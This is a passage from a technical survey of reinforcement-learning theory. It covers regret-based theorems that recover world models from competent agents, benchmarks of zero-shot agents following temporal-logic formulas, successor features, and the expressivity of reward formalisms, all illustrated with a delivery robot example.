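Nayebi assumes low regret on average over a family of bets, not in every case, and allows the agent to choose at random.

Each bet offers two options, exactly one of which will win. Let m be the margin of the bet, the distance between either option's probability of winning and one half, and let w be the probability that the agent picks the less likely option. Nayebi divides the agent's regret by the best achievable probability of success, so that his normalised regret is the same as the fractional shortfall used for temporal-logic goals. For a single bet it equals

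w × 4m / (1 + 2m).

If the better option wins with probability 0.8, the margin is 0.3, and a robot that picks the wrong option one time in five has a normalised regret of 0.15. If the better option wins with probability 0.51, a robot that always picks the wrong one has a normalised regret of only 0.04. Low regret is therefore evidence of good predictions only when the margins are large enough.

In a fully observed environment, Nayebi uses the earlier bets that an action will lead to a given outcome on at most k of n attempts, or on more than k. Let δ̄ be the agent's average normalised regret over every combination of state, action, outcome and threshold k. The average error of the recovered transition probabilities is then at most

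√((1 + 2γ)/(1 − 2γ)) / √n + δ̄ (1 + 2γ)/(4γ) + a term of order 1/n,

for any γ between 0 and one half. With n = 1,000, δ̄ = 0.02 and γ = 0.25, the first two terms come to about 0.085.

The part of the bound that depends on δ̄ does not vanish as n grows. A robot that thinks the rehung door opens half the time, when the true probability is 0.3, loses nearly every long bet with k between about 0.3n and 0.5n, so its average regret for this outcome is about 0.2, the same as the error in its belief. In general, the average regret on these bets over long runs is close to the model's error.

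This handles systematic errors better than the theorem of Khetarpal and colleagues, which assumes that mistakes on different bets are independent. But an average over all transitions can hide ignorance of the few that matter. The delivery robot's building has 80 combinations of room, action and outcome. Only two are uncertain, because trying the office door can lead either to the office or back to the corridor. A robot that thinks the original door always opens is wrong by 0.2 on both, but its average error is only 0.005, and so is its average regret on long runs.

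### Bets on what the agent will observe

If the agent can't see the full state, Nayebi replaces these bets with bets on future observations. A test consists of a fixed list of actions and an event that may occur during them, such as "try the office door twice and hear it open". The agent bets for or against the event, and the environment then executes the listed actions whatever the bet was. The tests' probabilities of success, given the agent's history, make up the predictive state, which contains everything the history implies about the tests.

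The main theorem for this setting concerns tests with a margin of at least γ. If a share s of the tests have such a margin, the agent's average probability of choosing the wrong bet on them is at most

δ̄ (1 + 2γ) / (4γs).

For example, if the average normalised regret is 0.02 and half the tests have a margin of at least 0.25, the agent picks the wrong side of those tests at most 6 per cent of the time. The bound holds because every wrong choice on a test with a large margin adds at least a fixed amount of regret, so an agent with little regret can't make many of them.

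The tests must also be varied enough. Nayebi assumes that a fixed share of them have a success probability of at least ½ + γ and another fixed share have one of at most ½ − γ. If every test were nearly a coin toss, an agent could bet at random and have almost no regret. If nearly every event occurred, an agent that always bet "yes" would do well without predicting anything.

A bet of this kind shows only whether a probability is above or below one half. An optimal robot bets that the door will open whether the probability is 0.6 or 0.8, and Nayebi proves that in some environments even the answers to all such bets are not enough to determine the predictive state. To estimate the probability itself, one can offer the robot a choice between the test and a lottery with a known chance of winning, and vary that chance. With ten lotteries at 5, 15, … and 95 per cent, an optimal robot prefers a test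 with probability 0.8 to the eight lotteries with lower chances of winning, so the estimate is 8/10. With K lotteries, the average squared error is at most twice the average regret plus 1/(4K²).

Low regret also requires memory. Suppose the caretaker may have swapped the office door without the robot seeing it. After many successful attempts, the robot should expect the door to open with probability 0.8, and after many failures with probability 0.3. Its sensor reads "corridor" in both cases. A robot that keeps no record must bet the same way after both histories. Its best policy is always to bet that the door will open, which gives a normalised regret of 0 in the first case and 0.57 in the second, an average of about 0.29. Any agent with a lower average must have a memory that distinguishes the two histories.

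Nayebi derives several results from this one. If the right answer to the same question depends on a hidden condition that persists for a while, the agent's memory must keep track of that condition. He compares a variable that tracks such a condition to an emotion, because it influences behaviour across many tasks, but he makes no claim about feelings. If two agents do well on the same tests and their memories make no unnecessary distinctions, those memories must be the same except for how they are labelled.

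All these results concern agents that answer questions about the future, and unsurprisingly, answering them well requires prediction. The agent doesn't even choose the actions that follow its bet. The theorems are useful because they specify what the agent must predict, and how much prediction a given level of regret requires. Nayebi points out that no theorem of this kind can guarantee that an agent makes distinctions its goals never test.

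### When the agent must work out which environment it is in

Richens and Everitt let the agent know how its environment has changed. Yamin and colleagues study an agent that does not know which of several environments it is in and has to infer this from experience. Its goals are discounted Markov rewards.

They look for a bottleneck, a state that the agent has to pass through in two environments but where the right actions differ. The office corridor is a bottleneck if two buildings look the same but the office is to the north in one and to the south in the other. If the agent arrives with the same memory in both buildings, it will behave the same way in both, so it must do badly in at least one.

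Their first theorem measures how different the memories must be. Suppose that every nearly optimal policy reaches the bottleneck with probability at least ρ, within T steps, and that a wrong action there costs at least g in future reward. If the agent's regret ε is less than ½ργᵀg in every environment and for every goal, where γ is now the discount factor, its memory must differ between the two environments. The total variation distance between the two distributions of memory states, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they never overlap, is at least

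1 − 2ε / (ργᵀg).

With ρ = 1, γ = 0.9, T = 10, g = 0.5 and ε = 0.02, the distance is at least 0.77. If the bottleneck comes after 50 steps instead of 10, the theorem applies only when ε is below about 0.0013. A mistake that far ahead reduces discounted reward so little that an agent can ignore the difference between the buildings and still be nearly optimal.

To illustrate this, Yamin and colleagues built ForkWorld, a corridor that ends in a fork with one arm leading up and the other down. The goal is the end of one of the arms. In one version of the environment the controls for up and down work normally, and in the other they are swapped, but the agent doesn't know which version it is in. These are the average success rates over eight training runs:

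| Agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No memory | 0.19 |
| Sees the last few steps | 0.88 |
| Recurrent network, sees positions | 0.75 |
| Recurrent network, sees positions and past actions | 0.78 |
| No memory, but knows the version | 1.00 |
| Recurrent network that knows the version | 0.78 |

Committing to a random arm would succeed half the time. The agent without memory did worse because contradictory training signals often kept it from committing to either arm at the fork. The recurrent networks probably fell short of 1.00 because they were harder to train. Lack of memory does not explain their shortfall, since a recurrent network that was given the version did no better.

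Yamin and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to predict the version from each agent's internal state at the fork. On the first visit it did no better than chance for any agent, because nothing in the corridor shows how the controls work. After an agent had tried an arm and come back, the classifier was right 97 to 100 per cent of the time for the agents with memory and 50 per cent for the agent without it.

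This fits the idea behind the theorem but doesn't test the theorem, which compares the agent with an ideal one that knows the version from the start. The ideal agent passes the fork only once. When a real agent first reaches the fork, its memory can't distinguish the versions, so its regret can't be low enough for the theorem to apply. The experiment shows that agents learn to remember what a first attempt taught them.

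The second theorem of Yamin and colleagues gives conditions under which one can read transition probabilities from an agent's memory. Suppose we add a goal with utility 1 if the next state is the office and 0 otherwise. The value of trying the door is then the probability that it opens. If the agent's memory contains enough information to estimate the values of many such goals, it also contains an approximate model of what each action will do next. In ForkWorld, for the recurrent network that received only positions, a decoder trained on the internal states reduced errors in predicting the next state at the fork from 46 to 17 per cent. A decoder brought no improvement for the agent without memory.

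### Models that predict values correctly

The link between values and transition probabilities also appears in work on model-based reinforcement learning. In *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020) ask how accurate a model has to be if the agent uses it only to calculate values.

Planning of this kind relies on the Bellman update. For a policy π and a function v that assigns a value to each state, the update gives each state s the new value

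average of [ r(s, a) + γ v(s′) ],

where the average is over the actions a that π may choose and the next states s′ that may follow. Two models are value equivalent, for a set of policies and a set of value functions, if every policy and function in those sets gives the same update with both models.

Suppose the value function assigns 10 to the office, 5 to the corridor and 0 to the mail room. In the original building, trying the office door from the corridor leads to the office with probability 0.8 and back to the corridor otherwise, so the average value of the next room is 9. A model in which the attempt leads to the office with probability 0.9 and to the mail room with probability 0.1 also gives 9. The model is therefore equivalent to the true one for this value function, although it predicts a move that can't happen. A value function that assigns 10 to the mail room and 0 everywhere else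 distinguishes the two, because the average is 0 in the building and 1 in the false model.

Adding a policy or value function can shrink the set of equivalent models but never enlarge it. With all policies and all functions, only the true model remains, provided it was among the candidates. Grimm and colleagues show that far fewer are enough in a finite environment. For the delivery robot, five policies and four functions would determine every transition probability. Each policy always takes a different one of the robot's five actions, and each function assigns 1 to a different room and 0 to the others. Adding a function that is a weighted sum of earlier ones doesn't shrink the set further.

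Grimm and colleagues are mainly interested in the opposite case, where an agent with limited capacity may do better with a model that is accurate only about the values it will use. They argue that this explains the success of systems such as MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, which plans with a learned model. *Deciding What to Model* (2022) gives the general rule that the set of equivalent models grows as the sets of policies and value functions shrink. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) notes that such models can ignore aspects of the environment unrelated to the task and can outperform conventional models of the same capacity.

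Like the other theorems, the principle implies that only one model can meet a wide range of demands, while many can meet a narrow range. But it applies to models rather than behaviour, and it assumes that we can read exact numerical values from a model. A competent agent only needs to rank its options correctly, so a robot that overestimated every value by half would still make the right choices.

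### Beliefs and models attributed to an agent

Decision theorists have long inferred beliefs from choices. In the 1950s, Leonard Savage proved that if an agent's preferences among all its possible actions satisfy certain axioms of rationality, the agent behaves as if it had definite probabilities and utilities and maximised expected utility. This is a representation theorem, meaning it shows that one can describe the agent this way.

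The beliefs that Savage's theorem attributes to an agent may be wrong. A robot could be certain that the office door never opens, plan every errand around this belief, and still have preferences that satisfy all of Savage's axioms. From the theorem we could correctly infer that the robot assigns probability 0 to the door opening, but we would learn nothing about the door. Richens and colleagues point out that one might even be able to fit a world model and a utility function to an agent that picks every action at random, although such an agent has no need to learn anything. Their own theorem recovers facts about the environment because it assumes that the agent succeeds there.

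The same questions can also recover the agent's beliefs, with the same limits on the error, if we assume that the agent does nearly as well as possible according to its own world model instead of in the real environment. This result requires less of the agent than Savage's theorem does, since the agent has to reveal only its preferred action, not a ranking of all actions, and may be somewhat inconsistent. However, it assumes from the start that the agent has a world model.

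The good regulator theorem is the best-known claim that control requires a model. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) claimed to prove that any regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must be "isomorphic with the system being regulated". The most successful regulator, in their sense, makes the outcome as predictable as possible by minimising its entropy. According to Richens and colleagues, Conant and Ashby showed that such a regulator must follow a deterministic policy, under several strong assumptions. The policy's assignment of actions to states then counts as the model.

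*A straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem* uses the example of a thermostat that responds to random changes in the outside temperature. If it turns the heating up on cold days and down on mild ones, its settings mirror the weather. But if the room is so well insulated that a low setting always keeps it at 20 degrees, the best and simplest policy is to leave the heating on low, and this constant policy would also count as a model of the weather. John Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, called the title and summary of the original good regulator paper perhaps "the most misleading" he had ever seen on a mathematical paper. Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, objects that the definition of an internal model is so permissive that it covers systems that don't use one.

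The newer theorems exclude constant policies by making them fail. Richens and Everitt consider only tasks where the best decision depends on the environment's probabilities, and Nayebi requires tests with confident answers on both sides. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025) uses "model" in a different sense. There, an agent is a good regulator exactly when an observer can interpret its internal states as beliefs about an environment, with the agent updating these beliefs and acting on them. Every good regulator therefore has a model, but the model is part of the interpretation, as in Savage's theorem, and need not match the true environment.

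## Trained agents given a new formula or a new reward function

The theorems so far assume an agent that already succeeds at many goals. Researchers have also tried to build such agents. They train a single policy, then measure how well it does, without further training, on a formula or reward function that was not used in training. The ability to do well on these new tasks is called zero-shot generalisation.

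### Keeping track of a formula

An agent has to keep track of which parts of a formula it has already completed. *LTL2Action* (Vaezipoor, Li et al., 2021) does this by rewriting the formula after every step, a procedure called progression. When the delivery robot enters the office, ◇(office ∧ ◇mail) becomes ◇mail. When it then enters the mail room, the formula becomes "true".

The agent receives the rewritten formula along with its observation. It gets a reward of 1 when the formula becomes true and −1 when it becomes false, for example because the robot has entered a forbidden room. This reward is Markov when the state includes the rewritten formula. Vaezipoor and colleagues proved that a policy that sees only the current state and the rewritten formula can do as well as one that remembers everything.

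The agent trained in LetterWorld, a 7 by 7 grid in which each of twelve letters occupies two random squares. Every training run used a new, randomly generated formula. One family of tasks, in which the agent has to visit several lists of letters in order, contains more than 5 × 10³⁹ formulas, so nearly every test formula was new to the agent. The best version completed practically all of the test tasks. When the longest lists grew from 5 letters to 15, it still completed 98 per cent, but its discounted return fell from 0.48 to 0.009 because longer tasks take more steps and each step reduces the reward by 6 per cent.

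Progression gives no reward for a formula such as □◇office, "keep returning to the office forever", because no finite number of steps makes it true or false. Later methods instead translate the formula into a Büchi automaton, a state machine whose transitions depend on which propositions are true at each step. Some of its states are accepting, and a trajectory satisfies the formula if it can take the automaton through accepting states infinitely often.

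For ¬charging U (office ∧ ◇mail), "stay out of the charging room until you reach the office, then get to the mail room", the automaton needs these states:

| Automaton state | To move on, reach | Avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Office | Charging room |
| Office visited | Mail room | Nothing |
| Finished (accepting) | – | – |
| Failed | – | – |

Once the robot finishes, the automaton stays in the accepting state forever, which counts as visiting it infinitely often. For □◇office ∧ □◇mail, the automaton has a cycle instead, and it reaches an accepting state each time the robot has visited both rooms.

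Each of the first two rows is a reach-avoid subgoal. An algorithm searches for every route to an accepting state that the automaton can keep returning to, and lists the subgoals along each route. A formula that contains "or" may have several routes, so the agent has to choose one.

### Looking ahead or taking one subgoal at a time

*DeepLTL* (Jackermeier and Abate, 2024) trains agents on whole sequences of subgoals. Each training run starts with a random sequence, and the agent gets a reward of 1 for completing it and −1 for touching anything it currently has to avoid. The sequences start short and grow to a length of three in LetterWorld. When given a formula, the agent estimates how well it would do on each route through the formula's automaton and follows the one with the highest estimate. Jackermeier and Abate acknowledge that the automaton can grow doubly exponentially with the length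 of the formula, so for some formulas it would be too large to construct.

Guo, Işık and colleagues (2025), in *One Subgoal at a Time*, took the opposite approach. Their agent, GenZ-LTL, sees only the current subgoal, which makes the training problem much smaller. With four colours that never overlap, there are only 32 possible subgoals (four targets, each with any selection of the other three colours to avoid) but tens of thousands of sequences of three subgoals. Seeing only one subgoal also prevents the agent from being confused by sequences longer than those in its training.

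Guo and colleagues worked mainly with ZoneEnv, a walled floor with two circular zones of each of four colours. The robot steers and accelerates, and its sensors measure the distance to each colour in every direction. GenZ-LTL merges these readings into two sets, the distances to the nearest target and to the nearest forbidden zone. If the subgoal is to reach blue and avoid green, for example, the policy doesn't receive the colours, so it has to learn to solve only one kind of problem.

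GenZ-LTL also makes avoiding forbidden zones a constraint. In DeepLTL, the penalty of −1 is part of the same sum as the reward, so an agent may accept some risk of a violation for a better chance of reaching the target. In GenZ-LTL, a safety signal is 1 in a forbidden zone and −1 elsewhere, and the agent learns to predict the highest value this signal will take on its path. Training searches for the policy that earns the most reward while keeping that value at or below zero wherever possible. If a formula offers several subgoals, the agent picks the one with the highest expected reward minus a learned multiple of the predicted risk.

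Some subgoals are impossible to reach. The formula ¬yellow U ((blue ∧ green) ∨ magenta) allows the robot to finish either where blue and green overlap or in a magenta zone. If no blue and green zones overlap, an agent that chooses the first option may search forever. GenZ-LTL abandons a subgoal after a time limit based on how long subgoals took in training, then tries the other one. Guo and colleagues found that the earlier agents, which had no such rule, often got stuck.

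### Success on unseen formulas

Guo and colleagues trained each method for 15 million steps and tested it on sixteen formulas. They took eight from Jackermeier and Abate and wrote another eight with longer sequences and more prohibitions. Each figure below is an average over four formulas, with five separately trained agents and 100 runs per agent on each formula. A violation is a run that breaks the formula in a way that nothing later in the run can undo.

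| Formulas | DeepLTL: success | DeepLTL: violation | GenZ-LTL: success | GenZ-LTL: violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LetterWorld, earlier | 87% | 0% | 98% | 0% |
| LetterWorld, longer | 76% | 1% | 95% | 0% |
| ZoneEnv, earlier | 91% | 4% | 99% | 1% |
| ZoneEnv, longer | 87% | 3% | 98% | 1% |

LTL2Action did much worse, succeeding in between 3 and 36 per cent of runs on the four longer ZoneEnv formulas. One of these formulas requires the robot to reach blue without touching magenta or yellow, then yellow without touching green, then green, then magenta without touching blue. DeepLTL satisfied it in 78 per cent of runs and violated it in 12 per cent, while GenZ-LTL satisfied it in 97 per cent and violated it in 1 per cent. On the other three, DeepLTL almost never violated the formula, and it failed because runs ended before it had finished.

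Guo and colleagues also tested plain sequences of up to twelve colours. DeepLTL's success rate fell quickly as the sequences grew, while GenZ-LTL's stayed high. They attribute DeepLTL's decline to the sequences being longer than those in its training. That can't be the whole explanation, because DeepLTL did well in Jackermeier and Abate's own LetterWorld tests, which also went far beyond the training length of three. It completed 98 per cent of sequences of twelve letters, and 95 per cent of sequences of six letters with a forbidden letter at each stage. LTL2Action completed 89 and 13 per cent.

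The two groups also report different scores for DeepLTL on the same formulas. On the four earlier LetterWorld formulas, Jackermeier and Abate measured an average success rate of 99 per cent, and Guo and colleagues measured 87. In the original tests, the agent drew each action at random according to its policy's probabilities, whereas Guo and colleagues removed this randomness. They found that random actions raise both DeepLTL's success rate and its violation rate, and they argue that an agent may satisfy a reach-only formula just by wandering. This is a fair warning, but if the agent will also choose its actions at random in practice, its higher success rate is real. Researchers should therefore report whether the agent they tested acted randomly.

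GenZ-LTL can handle colours that were absent from training. On formulas with three stages and two forbidden colours per stage, it succeeded in 96 per cent of runs with the original four colours and in 93 per cent with ten. The policy receives only "target" and "forbidden", and the new colours produce the same kinds of reading, which makes the result less surprising. Guo and colleagues point out that the method would still fail on a new proposition about something else, such as the robot's speed.

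The largest gap came when Guo and colleagues replaced the simple robot with a simulated four-legged one. GenZ-LTL succeeded in 95 per cent of runs on the earlier ZoneEnv formulas and 93 per cent on the longer ones, compared with 9 and 0 per cent for DeepLTL. However, this robot can fall on its head, which ends the run, and DeepLTL had trouble learning to walk. The comparison therefore measures learning to walk safely as much as following formulas. On three of the longer formulas, DeepLTL had a violation rate of 0 because it never got far enough to violate anything, so a violation rate means little without the success rate.

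Guo and colleagues tested goals that never end by running the agents for ten times as long as in training. One formula requires the robot to keep visiting blue and green forever and never touch yellow or magenta. DeepLTL touched a forbidden zone in 39 per cent of runs and GenZ-LTL in 7 per cent. These figures apply only to runs of that length. If GenZ-LTL kept making mistakes at a steady rate, it would be certain to touch a forbidden zone eventually, so its probability of satisfying the formula would be 0, not 0.93.

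### When the first subgoal decides the second

An agent that considers only its current subgoal can make the rest of its task impossible. Vaezipoor and colleagues demonstrated this with two rooms whose doors lock behind the agent. Both rooms contain a blue square, but one also has a red square and the other a green one. The task is either "blue, then red" or "blue, then green", with equal probability. An agent told only to reach blue has no reason to prefer the correct room, so it succeeds half the time. Their agent, which is given the whole remaining formula, learned to choose the correct room.

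*Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions* (2026) repeats the test with one-way conveyor belts instead of locking doors. The robot has to pick up a parcel and then either a hammer or a wrench, which are in different rooms. Any method that isolates the first subgoal is limited to 50 per cent, but an agent that received a description of the whole automaton state quickly learned the optimal policy.

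GenZ-LTL would face the same limit, since it treats "reach a parcel" the same way in both tasks. Guo and colleagues call their method myopic and accept that it can therefore miss a solution. This rarely matters in their test worlds, LetterWorld and ZoneEnv, where a robot that chooses a poor first target can usually still complete the task by a longer route. On the four earlier ZoneEnv formulas, GenZ-LTL's successful runs took 255 steps on average, compared with 220 for DeepLTL, which can plan its route around later targets. On the longer formulas, GenZ-LTL was faster, at 409 steps compared with 505.

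Richens and colleagues assume conditions that exclude such traps, so a myopic agent can look general in a building that meets those conditions but fail half of its errands in a building with locking doors.

In *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations*, Jackermeier, Giuri and colleagues (2026) write each subgoal as a short logical formula, such as "a and not c", to try to make subgoals easier to learn. The policy can still take later subgoals into account as it pursues the current one. An earlier version under the same title (2025) points out that DeepLTL treats each combination of true propositions as a separate goal, so learning to reach a blue zone and a green zone separately doesn't teach the agent to reach a place where they overlap. With a logical formula, the agent can use what it has learned about "blue", "green" and "and".

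*SpecMAGIC* (2026) extends the method of dividing a task into subgoals to teams of agents. A central planner chooses subtasks for all the agents, and each agent carries out its part with its own policy. The central planner may become a bottleneck as the team grows.

### A new reward function

An agent that must handle many reward functions can represent where a policy will take it separately from the reward for being there. If it knows how often the policy will take it to each room, it can calculate the policy's value for any reward on rooms with simple arithmetic. André Barreto and colleagues developed this idea in 2017 under the name successor features.

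The method starts with features φ(s, a, s′), a list of numbers that describe each transition. For the delivery robot, we can use one feature for each room, equal to 1 if the robot is in that room after the step and 0 otherwise. A fifth feature is 1 when the robot passes from the corridor into the office.

For a policy π, the agent then learns the successor features ψ^π(s, a), the expected discounted sum of each feature if it takes action a in state s and follows π afterwards. With γ = 0.9, a room that the robot occupies at every step counts as 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, or 10. If the robot is in the corridor of the original building, where the office door opens four times in five, two policies have these successor features:

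| Policy | Corridor | Office | Charging room | Mail room | Entries to office |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the office and stay | 0.24 | 9.76 | 0 | 0 | 0.98 |
| Go to the charging room and stay | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

A new reward function is a list of weights w, one for each feature. If we have only examples of rewarded transitions, we can estimate the weights by linear regression. The value of a policy is then w · ψ^π, the sum of each weight times its successor feature, so the robot can choose between its policies without any new training. Suppose each step in the office gives a reward of 1 and each step in the charging room gives 0.5. The first policy has a value of 9.76 and the second has a value of 5, so the robot heads for the office. If the charging room gives 0.98 instead, the second policy has a value of 9.8. The office still gives more reward per step, but its door might stick,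 so the robot goes to the charging room.

The agent can also combine its stored policies into new ones. In each state, it calculates the reward it would expect from taking each action and then following whichever stored policy is best, and it takes the action with the highest result. Suppose the new reward is 1 for each entry to the office. If the robot is inside and waits, it can expect no reward from then following either stored policy. But if it steps into the corridor and then follows the first policy, it can expect 0.9 × 0.98, or 0.88. So it leaves, and in the corridor the same calculation leads it to go back in. Starting in the corridor, it earns 4.65 by going in and out forever, although neither stored policy earns more than 0.98.

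If the successor features are exact, the combined policy is at least as good as every stored policy for the new reward, but it may still be far from optimal. Suppose the robot is in the office and only the mail room gives a reward. Whatever the robot does first, neither stored policy will then take it to the mail room, so every action appears to be worth 0 and the robot may never leave, even though the best policy would earn 9.

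The choice of features is another limit. Without the fifth feature, the robot could not distinguish entering the office from waiting in it, and no weights on the rooms would express the reward for entering.

### Learning the features and the policies together

In 2021, Ahmed Touati and Yann Ollivier proposed forward-backward representations, which remove the need to choose features and policies by hand. Let M^π(s, a, s′) be the expected discounted number of visits to state s′ if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows policy π. For a reward r that depends on the state the agent arrives in, the value of action a in s under π is the sum of M^π(s, a, s′) × r(s′) over all states s′.

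The agent learns two functions, F (forward) and B (backward), each of which returns a list of d numbers. It also has a whole family of policies, one for each list z of d numbers. The policy π_z takes the action with the highest F(s, a, z) · z. Training adjusts F and B so that, for every z,

M^(π_z)(s, a, s′) ≈ F(s, a, z) · B(s′) × ρ(s′),

where ρ(s′) is the share of the training data in which the agent arrives in s′. No reward appears in this equation, so the agent can learn from its movements alone.

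When a reward function r arrives, the agent computes

z_r = the sum over all s′ of ρ(s′) × r(s′) × B(s′),

which is the average of r × B over the training data. It then follows the policy for z_r. To see why this works, multiply F(s, a, z_r) by z_r. By the training equation, the result is approximately the sum of M(s, a, s′) × r(s′), which is the value of action a under r. The policy for z_r therefore always takes the action with the highest value, given that it will continue to follow the same policy. A policy with this property is optimal. If the training equation held exactly, the agent would have an optimal policy for every reward function on states.

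In the delivery building, four numbers, one for each room, are enough for an exact solution. Large environments need an approximation, with d far below the number of states, and the agent then can't distinguish between some rewards. Suppose the robot has only three numbers, B is the same for the office and the charging room, and both rooms are equally common in the training data. A reward of 1 in the office and −1 in the charging room gives z_r = 0, and so does the opposite reward. The robot therefore behaves the same way for both, and its return under one is the negative of its return under the other. Starting from the corridor, the best possible returns are 9.76 and 10, so the robot's regret must be at least 9.88 for one of the two rewards.

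This happens whenever d is smaller than the number of states. With a million states and d = 100, there are at least 999,900 linearly independent reward functions for which z_r is 0, and the agent can't distinguish any of them from no reward. The agent could still do well on the rewards people actually give it. Researchers have often tested agents of this kind on simulated bodies with hand-written rewards for standing, walking or running. Such rewards depend on a few quantities like speed and posture, which a short list of numbers may capture well.

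### Who chooses the test goals

A new goal can differ from the training goals in several ways. Vaezipoor and colleagues drew most of their test formulas from the generator that produced the training formulas. Jackermeier and Abate wrote complicated formulas by hand, and Guo and colleagues added harder ones. A formula can be entirely new even though the agent has met every part of it. For example, all the subgoals in Guo and colleagues' main tests are of a kind that GenZ-LTL practised in training, since it trained on subgoals drawn evenly from the whole set.

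León, Shanahan and Belardinelli (2021), in *In a Nutshell, the Human Asked for This*, kept some test conditions out of training. For example, their agent might learn to reach orange lava in training and be told to avoid it only in the test. In a second world, based on Minecraft, the test instructions involved objects the agent had never seen. They also trained on maps up to 10 squares wide and tested on maps up to 22. This kind of novelty is harder, but the scores aren't comparable with the success rates above, because León and colleagues may count an instruction as satisfied even if the agent broke the prohibition on the way, and they report reward as a percentage of the best run's reward.

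None of these tests resembles the bets in Richens and colleagues' proof, which are on single, uncertain attempts at the office door. GenZ-LTL's version of temporal logic has no "next" operator, and no rule in LetterWorld makes a move fail. The tests also include goals that Richens and colleagues leave out, such as "never touch magenta". A high score on one set of goals therefore doesn't imply competence on the other.

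Averages also don't show which goals an agent fails. DeepLTL succeeded 98 per cent of the time on a formula with eleven different letters, whose automaton has 656 states. It succeeded 82 per cent of the time on a much shorter formula, which requires it to avoid five letters until it reaches a sixth and then to find a seventh. Jackermeier and Abate conclude that difficulty depends mainly on the environment, not on how complicated the formula looks. Averaging over formulas grouped by length would not show this.

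Averages over separately trained agents raise a similar problem. In FlatWorld, a test world with a fixed map of overlapping coloured regions, LTL2Action's mean success rate on one formula was 63 per cent, with a standard deviation of 50 points between the five agents, so some must have succeeded nearly always and others hardly ever. Jackermeier and Abate describe how this can happen when there are many propositions. If an agent fails to learn how to reach one region, it fails every formula that requires that region.

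Success on sampled formulas does not establish a bound over all formulas. If an agent completed 3,000 formulas drawn at random from the 5 × 10³⁹ in LTL2Action's largest family without failing any, we could be 95 per cent confident that it fails on at most about one formula in a thousand. It could still fail every time on 5 × 10³⁶ formulas, and one such formula is enough to violate the worst-case bound of Richens and colleagues.

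Longer formulas weaken the guarantee further. GenZ-LTL completes 96 per cent of formulas with three stages. If the stages are independent, it would complete only about half of formulas with 50 stages, even without a time limit.

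## What temporal logic and utility functions can each express

Testers can measure an agent only on goals they can write down. Neither formulas nor reward functions can express every goal, so testers may miss a difference between two agents because they cannot state the goal on which the agents differ.

Subramani and colleagues compared 17 formalisms, or ways of stating an objective, by the rankings of policies they can produce. In a given environment, each objective ranks the policies from best to worst, possibly with ties. One formalism can express another if, in every finite environment, it can produce every ranking that the other can. Subramani and colleagues settled all 289 ordered pairs by proof or counterexample. Five of the formalisms are:

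| Formalism | What the designer specifies | Score of a policy |
|---|---|---|
| Markov reward | A number for each transition and a discount factor | Expected discounted sum |
| Reward machine | A Markov reward that can change as events occur | Expected discounted sum |
| Limit-average reward | A number for each transition, without a discount | Long-run average per step |
| LTL | A formula | Probability that it comes true |
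| Trajectory utility | A number for each whole trajectory | Expected value |

A reward machine has a finite number of internal states. Each event in the environment can move the machine to another state, and this move determines which rewards apply. For example, a machine with the states "not delivered" and "delivered" can reward the delivery robot only the first time it enters the office, which removes the incentive to go in and out forever.

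Trajectory utility can express everything that LTL, discounted sums, reward machines and long-run averages can. An LTL formula is a trajectory utility that equals 1 if the trajectory satisfies the formula and 0 if it doesn't. A policy that satisfies the formula with probability p therefore has an expected utility of 1 × p + 0 × (1 − p) = p, which is also its score under LTL. Discounted sums, reward machine totals and long-run averages are trajectory utilities too, because they depend only on the trajectory.

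A reward machine with a single internal state is a Markov reward, so reward machines can express everything that Markov rewards can. For every other pair among the remaining four formalisms, each can produce rankings that the other cannot.

### A formula that no Markov reward can match

Suppose the robot starts in a corridor next to a storeroom whose door locks behind it for good. At each step it enters the storeroom with probability α and otherwise waits. The goal is □¬storeroom, which means "never enter the storeroom".

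If α is 0, the formula is true with probability 1. If α is even slightly above 0, the probability that the robot is still in the corridor after t steps is (1 − α)^t, which approaches 0 as t grows, so the formula is false with probability 1. Under LTL, the robot that never enters therefore ranks above all the others, which are equally bad.

No Markov reward produces this ranking. With a discount factor of 0.9, rewards after the first 100 steps carry only about 0.003 per cent of the total weight. A robot with α = 0.0001 has a 99 per cent chance of behaving exactly like the waiting robot for the first 100 steps, so their expected returns must be close. For any rewards and discount factor, the difference in expected return shrinks towards 0 as α does. So if all robots with a positive α have the same expected return, the waiting robot must have it too.

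The table shows this for a reward of 1 per step of waiting:

| α | LTL | Discounted reward | Limit-average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| 0.001 | 0 | 9.90 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 9.08 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 4.74 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Extra memory doesn't help, because the current room shows whether the robot has broken the rule. A reward machine fails, as a Markov reward does, because it discounts the future. Limit-average reward succeeds because a finite time in the corridor doesn't change the average if the robot then stays in the storeroom forever.

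Because of that same feature, limit-average reward does not depend on anything temporary. If the robot can reach the office through an east or a west passage and then stays there, both routes have the same long-run average reward. A Markov reward for entering the east passage distinguishes them, and so does the formula ◇east.

Whether LTL gives the better ranking depends on how long the robot will run. For a robot that works for a week, a risk of 0.001 per step is clearly better than walking straight into the storeroom, but the formula ranks them equally. The Markov reward in the table at least ranks the same robot best as the formula does.

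### A reward that no formula can match

For the opposite direction, Subramani and colleagues use an environment with one state and three actions. Suppose the robot stays in the mail room and can sort letters, tidy shelves or do nothing at each step. Its owner prefers a robot that always sorts to one that always tidies, and prefers tidying to doing nothing.

Rewards of 1 for sorting, 0 for tidying and −1 for doing nothing rank the three robots in that order, with returns of 10, 0 and −10 if γ is 0.9. A single temporal logic formula cannot produce this ranking, because each robot produces just one trajectory, on which the formula is either true or false. To rank sorting above tidying, the formula must be false for tidying, but to rank tidying above doing nothing, it must be true for tidying.

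In an environment with chance, a formula's score can take values between 0 and 1. These values measure how likely success is, not how good the result is. LTL therefore has no way to trade one result against another. Suppose a delivery is worth 10 and scuffing a wall costs 1:

| Outcome | Utility | "Deliver" | "Deliver without scuffing" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery, no scuff | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Delivery, scuff | 9 | 1 | 0 |
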